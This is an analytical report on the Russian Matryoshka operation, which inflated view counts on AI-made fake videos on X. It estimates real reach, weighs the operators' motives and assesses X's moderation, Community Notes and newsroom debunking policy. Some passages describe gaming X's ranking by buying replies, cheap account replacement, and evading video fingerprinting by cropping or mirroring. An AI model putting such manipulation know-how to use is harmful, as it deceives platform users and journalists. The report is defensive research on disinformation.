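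An investigator who has recorded the likes over time can exclude such a spike. For example, if 380 of 405 likes arrive in one minute and the other 25 over the next day, the estimate falls from 81,000 real views to 25 / 0.005 = 5,000. This also excludes any genuine likes from that minute, but there won't be many. If the operators spread the false likes out, this method doesn't work, and replies are the better starting point.

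Maristany de las Casas also recorded a post that had nine views just after it was posted and 114,600 a few minutes later. The study used ISD's own monitoring and came out on 4 September, six weeks before Bloomberg's feature. Antibot4Navalny is therefore not the only source for the sudden jump in views.

### Checking the estimate another way

The views that arrive after the jump provide a separate estimate. The invented post gained 300 views in the rest of its first day after the first hour. Pfeffer and colleagues found that the median tweet gets more than half of its first-day views after the first hour. If the bots had finished within the first hour and the real views followed this pattern, the post had fewer than 600 real views on its first day.

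That is a fifth of the estimate from the likes. Some of the likes may have been fake, X may have stopped showing the post after an hour, or the real audience may have arrived and left unusually quickly. Without more evidence, the write-up should give both numbers instead of only the more newsworthy one.

An account with two followers has almost no audience of its own, so an investigator should also look for genuine accounts that reposted the video. Reposts by large accounts can change the estimate more than anything else. Galeazzi and colleagues found a median of 0.056 views per follower for US election posts without links. At that rate, a repost by a real account with 50,000 followers would add about 2,800 views. This figure is rough because the median describes views of an account's own posts and doesn't measure the effect of X's recommendations.

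Searching for copies of the video also helps, because people can download a clip and upload it again. Each copy has its own view count, so an estimate based on one post will leave out the copies' viewers.

Bluesky gives a rough idea of how Matryoshka's posts perform without bots. In the second quarter of 2025, ISD detected no bot activity around the operation's posts there, and they averaged less than one like each. Bluesky is smaller than X and removed more than 90 per cent of the sampled posts, so these figures aren't a fair test of the posts' appeal on X. Still, they give no reason to think that the operation had a large real audience in addition to its fake engagement.

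### Estimates for the midterm clips

Mother Jones estimated that one post reached "a few thousand" users. This is close to the 3,000 views in the worked example only by coincidence, because the example's numbers are invented. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000 and the post had 200,000 views, the real audience was 1 to 2.5 per cent of the displayed count. The Stochastic Parrot found another estimate in the October coverage, given only as "negligible".

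Greenfield quoted MS NOW's September report as saying that the most popular posts got "dozens of interactions", which also allows a rough estimate of their views. Metricool's averages for likes, reposts and replies add up to about 15.5 per 1,000 views. If "dozens" means between 24 and 60, the most popular posts had about 1,500 to 3,900 real views each. If they drew interactions at a tenth of Metricool's rate, they would have had about 15,000 to 39,000 each.

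The September and October estimates are compatible but imprecise. MS NOW described the first few days of the campaign, when posts were still new, and some of those interactions may have been fake. Mother Jones's estimate is for a single post that had attracted a journalist's attention, so the post may not be typical. A midterm clip with 200,000 displayed views probably reached thousands of people, or perhaps far fewer.

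The total for the campaign is harder to estimate. If the operators published 280 to 560 clips in eight weeks and each had 3,000 real views, that would be 840,000 to 1.7 million real views. It wouldn't be 1.7 million people, because someone who follows an account that reposts one clip is likely to see others. At that scale, the total could consist of 50,000 people who each saw about 30 clips. (Storm-1516's video about Talarico, with its much higher count, has to stay out of this total.)

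Adding up displayed view counts gives a much less useful number. ISD's *Coordinated disinformation network uses AI, media impersonation to target German election* (2025) describes 48 accounts with the traits of Matryoshka that had received a total of 2.5 million views. Their average views per post rose from 23,689 in November and December 2024 to 65,578 in January 2025, an increase ISD attributed mainly to artificial methods. ISD also traced all 10,597 shares to a network of more than 6,000 bots. One post got all 202 of its reposts within the same minute.

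At Metricool's average repost rate, 2.5 million real views would have brought about 6,000 reposts from real people. ISD thought a small number of the shares and replies might be genuine and that the posts had probably reached some real users, but it didn't estimate how many.

### One breakout in 135

ISD's *Stolen voices* provides the best evidence on how often Matryoshka's posts reach a real audience. Of the 135 posts it collected from X between January and March 2025, only one gained substantial engagement from real people. Oremus and Jiménez reported this result in the Washington Post, writing that the other 134 "more or less fell flat".

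The successful post was a fake E! News video claiming that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had paid Angelina Jolie, Sean Penn, Ben Stiller and other actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine and make Zelensky more popular. Its displayed view count passed 4.2 million.

Other people had spread the video before Elon Musk's repost, which is the best-known part of the story. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told Oremus and Jiménez that it first went to a network of pro-Russian influencers with real followers. On 5 February 2025, an anonymous right-leaning account with more than 700,000 followers posted it, and Musk, who then had 220 million followers, reposted that account's post. ISD attributes the spread to a well-known conspiracy account and several high-profile figures who amplified its post, but doesn't name Musk. Neither source breaks down the 4.2 million views by who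 had shared the video, so the claim that it went viral because of Musk is plausible but goes slightly beyond the evidence.

The timing also helped the USAID video, which gave Musk a new accusation when he was attacking the agency almost daily and his Department of Government Efficiency was dismantling it. The video was also fairly believable. ISD found that extravagant lies, such as fake assassination plots and accusations of paedophilia, rarely influenced real conversations. The first midterm clips were of that kind. The Insider reported that their fake celebrities called Democrats "pedophiles" and "criminals". The made-up story about Senator Ossoff's undeclared properties is closer in style to the USAID video.

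One success in 135 is a rate of 0.7 per cent, but with only one success, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 4 per cent. ISD also missed some posts, because X removed them before the analysts could record them or because the searches didn't cover their subjects. A fake with millions of views is hard to overlook, so the missing posts were probably mostly failures, and the true rate for that period may have been lower.

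Even a low rate can produce a breakout if the operators publish enough. If each clip independently had a 1 in 135 chance, the chance of at least one breakout among *n* clips would be:

1 − (134/135)^*n*

The chance of at least one clip gaining traction reaches 50 per cent at about 93 clips, which the midterm operators could publish in 9 to 19 days. Joseph Bodnar of ISD made the same point to Oremus and Jiménez, telling them that one video in 100 gaining traction would be a win for the operation. But the clips' chances aren't independent or constant. They depend on the news, on what a few influential people are angry about that week, and on how quickly X removes the posts.

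In the second quarter of 2025, X removed 73 per cent of the Matryoshka posts in ISD's sample, up from about 20 per cent in the first. ISD found no notable engagement from real users among the posts still online. Some posts may have reached people before X removed them, though another success on the scale of the USAID video would probably have left traces elsewhere.

An average would also describe the operation's reach poorly. If the 134 unsuccessful posts had 3,000 real views each and all 4.2 million views of the USAID video were real, the average would be about 34,000 views per post, more than ten times what almost every post received. Reporting the median and the largest value separately would describe the results much better.

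### Effort is not impact

DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", a rule that applies to all of these numbers. DiResta spent years at the Stanford Internet Observatory analysing influence operations that platforms had taken down. The number of accounts, clips and posts shows how much work the operators did, not whether anyone paid attention. A false view count is also evidence of effort, although it looks like evidence of impact, because 200,000 false views show only that someone had them generated.

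DiResta gives the example of six fake networks that targeted the 2022 US midterms, three connected to China and three to Iran. Twitter released data on them in October 2022. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 per cent) had no likes, and the most successful had 31,303 engagements. Like Matryoshka, these networks posted a great deal and got very little response, with a few exceptions.

People confused the two after X announced in 2026 that it had found a Chinese bot farm. X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200, or 0.1 per cent, had posted about American AI and energy policy, including the cost of data centres. According to DiResta, politicians were soon talking as if all 200,000 had been manufacturing opposition to data centres. X didn't say how much engagement the 200 accounts had received or what the other 199,800 were doing.

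TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Linvill tested X's claim. A screenshot in X's announcement contained an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction". Linvill searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement, and thought X had probably suspended them before they could gain a following. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider. X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

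The check is a good model for other cases because it used a detail that X had published to find posts that could be counted. However, it covers only part of the network, since Linvill found 59 of the 200 accounts and the others may have used different hashtags. "No real humans" is also slightly too strong if it rests on engagement alone, because people can see a post without reacting to it. By the calculation used for the invented post, the 90 posts could have had several hundred real views in total even if none of them got a like, though that would still be very few for a campaign that politicians were citing as a national problem.

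### From reach to votes

Even a perfect estimate of reach would not show whether the videos changed anyone's mind. For a real view to affect an election result, the viewer has to watch enough of the clip to understand it, then believe it and change an opinion because of it. The viewer also has to be eligible to vote in the race, and to vote differently or stay home as a result.

Suppose a clip about Talarico reaches 2,500 people. If half can vote in the United States, that leaves 1,250. If a tenth of those live in Texas, 125 can vote in his race. If one in 100 of them changes their vote because of the clip, he loses about one vote. These fractions are invented, and a clip that spread mainly among Texans would change more votes. But someone who claims that the campaign changed thousands of votes has to explain which of the fractions was much larger.

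The effect on the margin also depends on how voters respond. A voter who switches from the Democrat to the Republican changes the margin by two votes, while a Democratic voter who stays home changes it by one. The celebrity clips told people not to support Democrats, so either response would have suited the operators.

The real viewers are unlikely to be a random sample of voters. People who follow accounts that share attacks on Democrats mostly dislike Democrats already and would not have voted for them anyway. Some other viewers are journalists, fact-checkers and researchers who see the posts through their work. One Matryoshka post from the German campaign tagged 16 news organisations. If a post reaches only a few thousand people, these professionals could make up a noticeable part of its audience.

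To measure persuasion, researchers could show a clip to a randomly chosen group, show a neutral video to another, and compare their opinions of the candidate afterwards. They would also need to ask again weeks later, because an effect can fade before election day. Surveying people who had seen the clip on X wouldn't work, because they would probably dislike the candidate more than average, and many would have done so before they saw it.

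Oremus and Jiménez describe research by Linvill and other academics, who found in 2025 that AI let propagandists produce more content, faster, without making it less credible to the people who came across it. Credibility is better evidence of persuasion than any view count, but a viewer can find a clip credible without changing their vote.

An effect on votes would be harder still to detect. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. In a state where eight million people vote, that is about 240,000 votes, so a poll couldn't detect a campaign that changed a few hundred. The election result wouldn't reveal the effect either, because a Democrat may lose for many other reasons or win despite losing some votes to the videos.

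The Stochastic Parrot's comparison of 18 outlets found that, as of 16 October, the evidence had not settled whether the videos had a measurable effect on any vote, poll or race. Mother Jones and MS NOW's estimates of audience size also predate the 3 November election. They support the view that few people saw a typical clip, which makes a large effect on the election unlikely, but they don't measure an effect on votes.

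## Explaining why an operation would fake its popularity

Nobody has published an instruction from Matryoshka's operators about view counts, so investigators have to infer the motive. A high count could be meant for ordinary users, for X's recommendation system, for journalists and fact-checkers, or for whoever pays for the operation. These audiences respond to different things, so the way the operators faked the numbers is some evidence of who they had in mind. The evidence isn't strong, because 200,000 false views cost about €13, and the operators could have spent that little without a very good reason.

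### Ordinary users

People often treat popularity as a sign that something is good or true, especially when they know little else about it. *Methods for detecting information manipulations in digital media* uses the term "manufactured consensus" for exploiting this habit with bots and inflated numbers, which make an idea that few people hold look widely supported.

Experiments show that false popularity can work. For *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran a website where 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Visitors saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers then inverted the counts, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded less music overall.

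Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested a much smaller signal on a news discussion site. They randomly gave some of 101,281 comments one fake up-vote each and others one fake down-vote. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to up-vote a comment with a fake up-vote than an untouched one, and the comments with fake up-votes ended with scores 25 per cent higher on average. The effect also appeared in political discussions. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect because later readers corrected them.

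*Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (2020), by Avram, Micallef and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to Matryoshka's material. It used a game called Fakey, which imitates a social media feed and shows a random engagement number with each news article. Over 19 months, more than 8,500 players saw about 120,000 articles, roughly half of them from low-credibility sources. The higher the number, the more willing players were to share or like a low-credibility article, and the less likely they were to check it.

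These results don't apply directly to view counts on X. None of the three experiments varied the number of views under a political video, and Fakey recorded players' actions in a game, not their beliefs. A download or an up-vote also implies that someone liked the item, whereas a view implies only that X displayed it. The music site's visitors chose from a list with the counts beside the titles, but on X a video usually starts playing as someone scrolls, with the count in small type underneath.

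A more basic problem is that a view count can influence only people who are already looking at the post. If a clip has 3,000 real viewers and the false count makes an extra one in 100 of them share it, the operators gain 30 shares. That might be worth €13, but only if some of those 30 people have a following.

An operator trying to impress ordinary users would also add likes and replies, which appear in the same row as the views. A video with 200,000 views and 15 likes could look unpopular. An ordinary tweet also gets views fastest in its first few minutes, so a count that takes an hour to climb comes too late to impress many real viewers.

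The September clips end with appeals to share them, which fits this explanation. The appeals would make little sense if the operators cared only about professionals. But such appeals are easy to add and may just be part of the script template.

### X's recommendation system

The operators might instead hope that fake views would make X show a video to more real people, but what X has published about its ranking makes this doubtful.

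In 2023 the company, then still called Twitter, released much of its recommendation code along with the weights it used at the time. For each user and each post, the system predicted how likely the user was to take various actions, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results. Part of the sum was:

0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) + 0.005 × P(watching at least half of the video)

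Other terms raised the score for likely actions such as visiting the author's profile, and a large negative weight applied to the chance that the user would report the post. There was no term for the number of views. Even a predicted 100 per cent chance that someone would watch half of a video added only 0.005 to the score, the same as a 1 per cent chance of a like.

A reply counted for far more than a like, with a weight of 13.5 compared with 0.5. At the average rates that Metricool found on X in 2025, likes would add about 0.012 × 0.5 = 0.006 to the score, and replies about 0.00094 × 13.5 = 0.013. This is only an illustration, since X makes a separate prediction for each user instead of applying an average. An operator who had read the code would therefore have paid for replies before views, even though replies cost more.

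X published a newer system in January 2026, built on a version of the Grok language model. It learns from each user's past behaviour and still adds up the weighted probabilities of a list of actions. That list now includes viewing a video and lingering on a post, but still not the post's total views. X didn't release the new weights, and it may have changed the system again by October.

The published code doesn't rule out every indirect effect. Some measure of a post's popularity could feed into the predictions, and bots that play a video to the end might lead the system to predict that people will watch it. But this would mainly affect predictions for accounts that behave like bots. If X failed to filter the bots out, 200,000 displays without a like could also lead the system to predict less interest in the video.

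Other operations have used methods better suited to gaining exposure. In the Moldovan campaign on TikTok, Biro found an account that had posted 140 comments in a few weeks, 69 of them under videos from just two accounts that published AI-made clips. Biro interpreted this as an attempt to manipulate TikTok's algorithm. In October, Doppelgänger's operators sought readers more directly. According to Alethea, more than 1,000 accounts quoted the operation's posts in replies to politicians, news outlets and sports accounts, where real people were already reading. They made an estimated 150,000 such posts in three days, but even these drew little authentic engagement.

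The view counts on the midterm clips stopped rising when the bots finished. If the fake views had led X to recommend the clips, real views would have kept coming. The operators may have hoped for that boost, but after several weeks without it they would have had good reason to try something else.

### Journalists and fact-checkers

Journalists and fact-checkers can't cover every fake, so they look for signs that one is spreading. A view count is the easiest sign to find and quote. Michigan Public (2024) reported in October that a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, had "racked up hundreds of thousands of views" on X. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud* also cited view counts for that video and for another about Haitian immigrants in Georgia. Both videos came from Storm-1516,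 and their views may have been largely real, but the examples show how a view count on X becomes part of the case for taking a fake seriously.

The best evidence about Matryoshka's motives comes from Germany. *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (Bernhard, 2026), an investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, examined the fakes about that autumn's state elections. The view counts on X suggested that the posts reached tens of thousands of people, and some media reports and politicians had repeated that claim. Bernhard found that the posts reached almost nobody. Experts and the German interior ministry thought the operators wanted the media and politicians to mention the fakes, because only those mentions gave the stories an audience.

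The operators emailed newsrooms, including CORRECTIV, asking them to check planted fakes, which supports this view. A high view count makes such an email more persuasive because a fact-checker who opens the link finds a video that seems to be spreading quickly.

Bernhard also noted that many of the fakes were in English despite carrying German media logos, and that some of the accompanying posts were in Spanish or Japanese. Few voters in Saxony-Anhalt would look for local news in Japanese, which suggests that those posts were not meant for them. The English is weaker evidence because the operators may have meant it for the pro-Trump American accounts that they also targeted with material about Germany. English is also the expected language for fakes about the midterms, so it doesn't indicate whether the American clips were meant for voters.

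The German campaign got attention. DW published a fact-check on 3 August that opened with Eric Stehr, who had found fake videos about himself online. Later that month Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, issued a warning. According to The Insider, the agency pointed to posts with the hashtag #TimeToDivideGermany. Warnings like this help the people the fakes attack, but they also show the operation's slogan to many more people than the bots did.

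In October, Political Wire similarly quoted Bloomberg's opening paragraphs on the inflated counts, including the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. More people may well have read the hashtag in news stories than on X. This doesn't show that the operators planned the coverage, since they would have received it whether or not they wanted it.

Odessa Journal, summarising ISD's 2025 research, offered a competing view, that the operation mainly sought real engagement and wide reach, and had failed. On that view, press coverage is at most a secondary benefit. The operators' emails to fact-checkers are evidence against this, as is their use of much the same method since 2023 despite only rare successes among real users.

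### The people who pay

An operation may have a client who wants proof that its money is having an effect. A contractor can add false views to a post and report the total as its audience. Forging a screenshot would be even easier, but a suspicious client could open the post and see the real number. If the contractor inflates the count on X itself, the client would see the inflated number there too.

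Russian influence contractors have kept and reported such figures before. Staff at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans online before the 2016 election. The US indictment of the company alleged that they tracked likes, comments, reposts and audience size, and received regular reports on how individual posts had done.

The fullest record comes from the Social Design Agency, one of the two companies behind Doppelgänger. In 2024 journalists obtained a large collection of its internal files. The investigative outlet VSquare reported that the agency credited its bots with 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year, or about 280,000 a day. The figure doesn't measure how many people read the comments.

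Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the agency had exaggerated its impact to its funders. It had even claimed that Western reports exposing its work were evidence of success. The US Department of Justice says the agency worked under the direction of the Russian presidential administration. Dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), an article about a newer investigation of Doppelgänger, says Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy head, is also responsible for online disinformation. An official in that position depends on summaries from below, so contractors have an opportunity and a reason to exaggerate their results.

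The Storm-1516 leak is less helpful here. Bernhard (2026) used it in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* to describe who funded Dougan and how extensively he worked for them, but proof that someone paid for an operation doesn't show how they judged its results.

The idea that Matryoshka's view counts are meant for a paymaster is conjecture. No public document contains a target for the network's views or a total reported to anyone, and the operators may not be contractors. The Social Design Agency's files make the idea reasonable, but they concern a different operation, with different staff and possibly a different arrangement with the state.

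### Which explanation fits the midterm posts

The October coverage mostly repeated one explanation. Drudge Retort's summary of Bloomberg's feature said the inflated counts were "creating illusion of popularity". *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, said the views were meant to make the stories seem more popular than they were. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle who was meant to be fooled, since voters, editors and Kremlin officials could all have believed the same count.

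Yuliia Dukach, an analyst at the private intelligence company Molfar, told Gordon that Storm-1516's fake videos were intended to discredit celebrities and candidates and reduce their support. She was describing the purpose of another operation's videos, so her remark doesn't explain Matryoshka's view counts. The German experts who spoke to CORRECTIV in September offered a more specific theory, that the operators want media coverage.

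| Intended audience | What would suit that audience | What researchers saw on the midterm posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary users | A high count within minutes, with likes and replies to match | A high count within an hour, with almost no likes |
| X's recommendation system | Likes and especially replies, followed by a growing real audience | Almost no likes, and a count that stopped |
| Journalists and fact-checkers | A high count before they look, and a message that leads them to the post | A high count; The Insider's description mentions hashtags but no tagged newsrooms |
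| Paymasters | A target number of views on each post | Up to 200,000 views, with no published list of counts |

The recommendation system is the least plausible target of the fake views. The operators inflated view counts, which its published code doesn't reward, but not the counts it does reward, such as likes. Ordinary users are a more plausible target, but the missing likes are hard to explain in that case too.

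A view count that jumps suddenly and then stops would work for impressing either journalists or the operation's funders. Both may look at a post hours or days later, when only the high total matters. The post might not need many likes either, as long as they don't compare likes with views. The pattern doesn't show which group the operation wanted to impress, because any order for a fixed number of views would produce it.

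Journalists are the most likely main audience for the inflated view counts, though probably not the only one. The operators have spent three years contacting newsrooms, and their accounts tagged news organisations in the Swedish and German campaigns. There is no comparable evidence that the counts are meant to impress whoever pays for the operation. The two motives could also reinforce each other, as they did at the Social Design Agency. A false count helps to get a fake into the news, and the contractor then reports the news story as a success.

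In August and September the bots added likes or reposts as well as views, but by October the likes had almost disappeared. The operators could have decided that views were enough, which would make sense if their audience was busy editors or distant officials. But X could also have removed the accounts that supplied the likes, or the operators could have switched to a cheaper supplier. In either of those cases, the change would be weak evidence of motive.

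Fact-checkers could test the newsroom explanation with records they already have. They could compare the view counts of midterm posts that someone emailed to them, or that tagged a news organisation, with those of other Matryoshka posts from the same days. If the operators boosted mainly the posts they sent to newsrooms, journalists were probably the target. It would also help to know whether views jumped before the email was sent.

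A quota would be more plausible if every post got roughly the same number of views, including those that nobody sent to a journalist. Two German posts that ISD examined had 110,200 and 114,600 views, a difference of 4 per cent. That similarity could reflect a standard target or the supplier's usual package, and telling which would require view counts for several hundred posts, not just two.

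## Deciding how to respond

If Matryoshka's operators inflate view counts mainly to impress journalists, newsrooms can thwart them by ignoring the counts. X could do more because it controls both the posts and the view counter.

### What X removed, and how quickly

X's rules already cover most of what the operators did. They forbid fake accounts and artificial engagement, including paid engagement. They also forbid deceptively altered media that is likely to cause widespread confusion about public issues. X can most easily act on the false views, because it only has to show that bots loaded the post, without judging whether a clip is false or satirical.

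On 14 October, two days before Bloomberg's feature, X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts for links to influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that X didn't say how many were linked to each country. The article doesn't mention Matryoshka, so we can't tell from it how many of the suspended accounts, if any, were the network's bots.

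The number of suspensions is also a poor measure of success, because suspended accounts are cheap to replace. At the StratCom price for ready-made X accounts, replacing all 13,000 would cost €169. Two weeks after the announcement, Graphika found X accounts, likely linked to China, that posed as American voters. One seemed to have replaced an account that X had removed (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*).

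The Swedish case shows in more detail how X handled Matryoshka. The first six videos appeared on 18 August, and Antibot4Navalny and Sweden's public broadcaster reported on them the next day. On the evening of 22 August, Nazari and Smirnova's organisations reported the posts to X as illegal impersonation, through the reporting tool that EU law requires. About 25 hours later X declined, replying that the content was "not subject to removal under the legal grounds of Scams and fraud". This didn't address the impersonation complaint. By the following day X had removed the posts anyway.

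Nazari and Smirnova concluded that X had acted against Matryoshka only after researchers flagged its posts. The Swedish dates are consistent with this, but they don't establish why X acted. The researchers had also alerted the European Commission, the Swedish regulator and the impersonated news organisations, and any of them could have contacted X. Researchers may also miss posts that X removes on its own within minutes. In ISD's sample from the second quarter of 2025, X removed 73 per cent of Matryoshka's posts, so it can remove most of them. But removal after six days is far too late for a post that gets nearly all its views in the first hour.

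X has responded to outside pressure before. In 2024, Georgia's secretary of state publicly called on Elon Musk to take down a fake video about voting in the state. A spokesperson then told NPR that X was acting against the posts under its Civic Integrity Policy, according to Michigan Public.

Which accounts X removes also matters. During the German campaign, X appeared to restrict some of the accounts that reposted the fakes but didn't consistently remove the seed accounts that published them. Restricting only the reposting accounts makes a video look less popular but leaves it online, where an influencer with real followers can still find it.

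X removed the first posts of the October videos about Talarico and Brown and suspended the users, but the Associated Press still found copies on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News. To catch copies, X could make a digital fingerprint of each video it removes and compare new uploads against it. Operators could evade a simple version by cropping or mirroring the picture. News reports and fact-checks that show part of the clip would also match, so a person should check each match before X deletes anything.

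Nazari and Smirnova argue that if Bluesky, a start-up with no revenue yet, can remove most of the operation's posts before they become visible, X can too. CheckFirst also found in 2025 that Bluesky had acted against most of the accounts involved, while X had done less. Bluesky has far fewer posts to search, and the operators may put less work into evading its moderators. Still, X has more money and more data about each account, so the comparison is mostly fair.

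### Whether X should correct the count

X could also leave a post up and remove the false views from its total, as YouTube does. The risk to honest accounts depends on whether X judges whole posts or individual viewers.

Suppose that 100,000 posts a day pass 10,000 views and 100 of them have false views. A detector that catches 95 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 95 posts with false views and 999 without. About 91 per cent of the flagged posts would be flagged by mistake. If X hid every flagged post, or its view count, it would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

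Judging individual viewers is much safer. If X mistook 1 per cent of real viewers for bots, an honest post with 200,000 views would drop to about 198,000, which few people would notice. If X caught 95 per cent of the false views on the invented post from earlier, its total would fall from 200,300 to about 10,300.

The errors would affect some posts more than others, though. X might more often mistake people for bots if they share an internet connection or use a screen reader, and posts popular with them would lose more views. X would need to check for this before using the system, and give authors a way to appeal.

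Subtracting false views is also better than penalising the author, because false views are so cheap that anyone could buy some for a rival's post to get the rival into trouble. If X only subtracts the views, the buyer gains nothing.

A simpler measure would be to count each account once per post. If 1,000 bots each loaded a post 200 times, the counter would show 1,000 views instead of 200,000. To reach 200,000, the operators would need 200,000 accounts, which would cost about €2,600 at the StratCom price instead of €13 for 1,000. They could reuse the accounts for the next clip, but X would have more accounts to detect. Honest authors' totals would also fall, from 200,000 to about 167,000 if the average viewer sees a post 1.2 times. X would have to explain the change to advertisers and creators who compare this year's figures with last year's.

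A correction that arrives a week later won't help an editor who looked at the post on the first afternoon. Until 2015, YouTube froze many public view counts at around 301 while it checked the views. X could similarly mark a suspicious count as provisional without hiding the post.

### What Community Notes can do

Community Notes are short corrections that users write and X displays under a post. A note becomes public only if enough raters with different political perspectives find it helpful, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains. This requirement makes it harder for one political side to use notes against the other, but it takes time and many notes never meet it. A study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, reported by Fortune (2025), found that more than 90 per cent of notes never became public.

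Estimates of the delay before a note appears vary widely. That study gives an average of 14 days in 2025, while *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a study of 2.2 million posts that found an average of 24.29 hours. The two may have sampled different notes, and a few notes that appear after months can raise an average considerably. Either delay is too long to catch a view count that jumps within an hour. In the second study, 99.3 per cent of misleading posts had a debunking comment from another user within two hours, so the replies are worth reading before a note appears.

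Coverage can also be inconsistent. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, ProPublica reviewed 2,000 posts with debunked claims and found no note on about 80 per cent. Some debunked images and videos had a note in one post but not in others. Matryoshka's many similar clips could easily cause the same problem. Its small real audience may make the problem worse, because a post that few people see will probably attract few raters. A missing note is therefore very weak evidence that a clip is real.

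Even an easily checked falsehood can go without a Community Note on X. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* examined a June 2026 rumour that one vote update had given the candidate Pratt no ballots. County records contradicted the rumour and professional fact-checkers had refuted it, but no notes appeared.

X now lets AI programs write notes, which could help with large batches of fakes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes, according to Indicator. But notes written quickly can be wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC clip of a Boston protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. Someone could similarly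 discredit a genuine broadcast by calling it a Matryoshka fake.

### When a newsroom should publish

A debunk can introduce a false story to people who would otherwise never have seen it. Suppose 3,000 people see a clip and 300 of them believe it. A newspaper then publishes a debunk that reaches 100,000 readers, including 15 of the believers, who all change their minds. If one reader in 1,000 later remembers the accusation but forgets that it was false, the article misleads about 100 people.

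If the clip really reached a million people, the same assumptions give it 100,000 believers, and the article corrects 5,000 of them while still misleading about 100 people. The fractions are invented, but they show why the decision depends on the size of the real audience, and an editor who counts fake views as people will publish too often.

A better threshold uses evidence that bots can't easily supply. A newsroom has good reason to debunk an individual clip if it can document at least one of these:

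- A real account with a large following, or another news outlet, has passed the clip on as true.
- A candidate, party or public official has repeated its claim.
- The clip could stop people voting, for example by giving a false date, or could put someone in danger.
- The person it attacks or impersonates wants a public correction.

For a national race, 50,000 followers is a reasonable threshold for a "large" account. A repost from an account that size could roughly double the real audience of a clip that had reached 3,000 people. A local newspaper should use a lower threshold. Someone also has to check that the account's followers are real, for instance by reading the replies to its ordinary posts.

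The Talarico video met this threshold when an account with 185,000 followers shared it, and the fake E! News video about USAID met it when an account with more than 700,000 followers did. Most of the midterm celebrity clips probably didn't meet it. It was still news that a known operation had released sixteen fakes in two days, but the story was about the campaign, and the clips were evidence of it.

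The Insider took this approach on 14 September, two days after the last of those posts. It described the common script, explained what Matryoshka was and withheld the links. The cover picture was an AI-generated illustration, not a frame from one of the fakes. However, the article printed both hashtags, which readers could use to search for the posts, and repeated the phrase "pedophile Democrats" in its headline, so withholding the links protected readers less. A more cautious version would have left the slur out of the headline and given the hashtags only to researchers and other newsrooms.

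The case for an early warning is that it can help people recognise clips the operators haven't made yet. Someone who knows the common script can spot the next fake without a separate fact-check, and the warning can stay useful for a long time. Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, cited researchers who said Kremlin-backed groups were renewing tactics from earlier elections.

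Warnings can also do harm. If people hear often enough that Russia is flooding X with fakes, a politician caught on a real recording can more easily dismiss it as fake. The operators can also show the coverage to their funders as proof of success. Reporters can limit both effects by describing specific posts and saying how few people probably saw them. If they mention the displayed count, they should explain in the same sentence that bots probably produced most of it. The count doesn't belong in the headline unless the false views are the story, as in Bloomberg's feature.

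Newsrooms also have to decide how to handle emails that ask them to check a fake. CheckFirst recorded more than 700 such emails between September 2024 and its 2025 report. If each took an hour to check, one person would need about 17 weeks of full-time work to check them all. Nazari and Smirnova's organisations warned Swedish civil society groups against spending their time this way. Newsrooms could instead keep a shared log, so that once one of them identifies a fake, the others can look it up. CheckFirst advises those who do publish to describe the wider campaign behind a fake rather than treat it as an isolated incident.

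### What US agencies told the public

Before the 2024 election, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly called Russia "the most active threat" and warned voters that actors linked to Russia were manufacturing videos to undermine the election, PolitiFact reported.

The agencies were less direct in 2026. On 16 October the FBI and CISA issued a joint alert about possible AI-powered cyberattacks on election officials and voters, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). CISA didn't respond when the Associated Press asked about the Brown and Talarico videos. Most of what voters heard about the classified assessment came from Warner and Himes, and Republicans could easily dismiss it as campaigning.

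The government had also cut back the units that used to do this work. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced deep cuts that included the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

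The administration argued that such units had helped censor Americans. That objection applies to officials pressing platforms to remove lawful posts, but much less to officials stating publicly that a particular video came from Russia.

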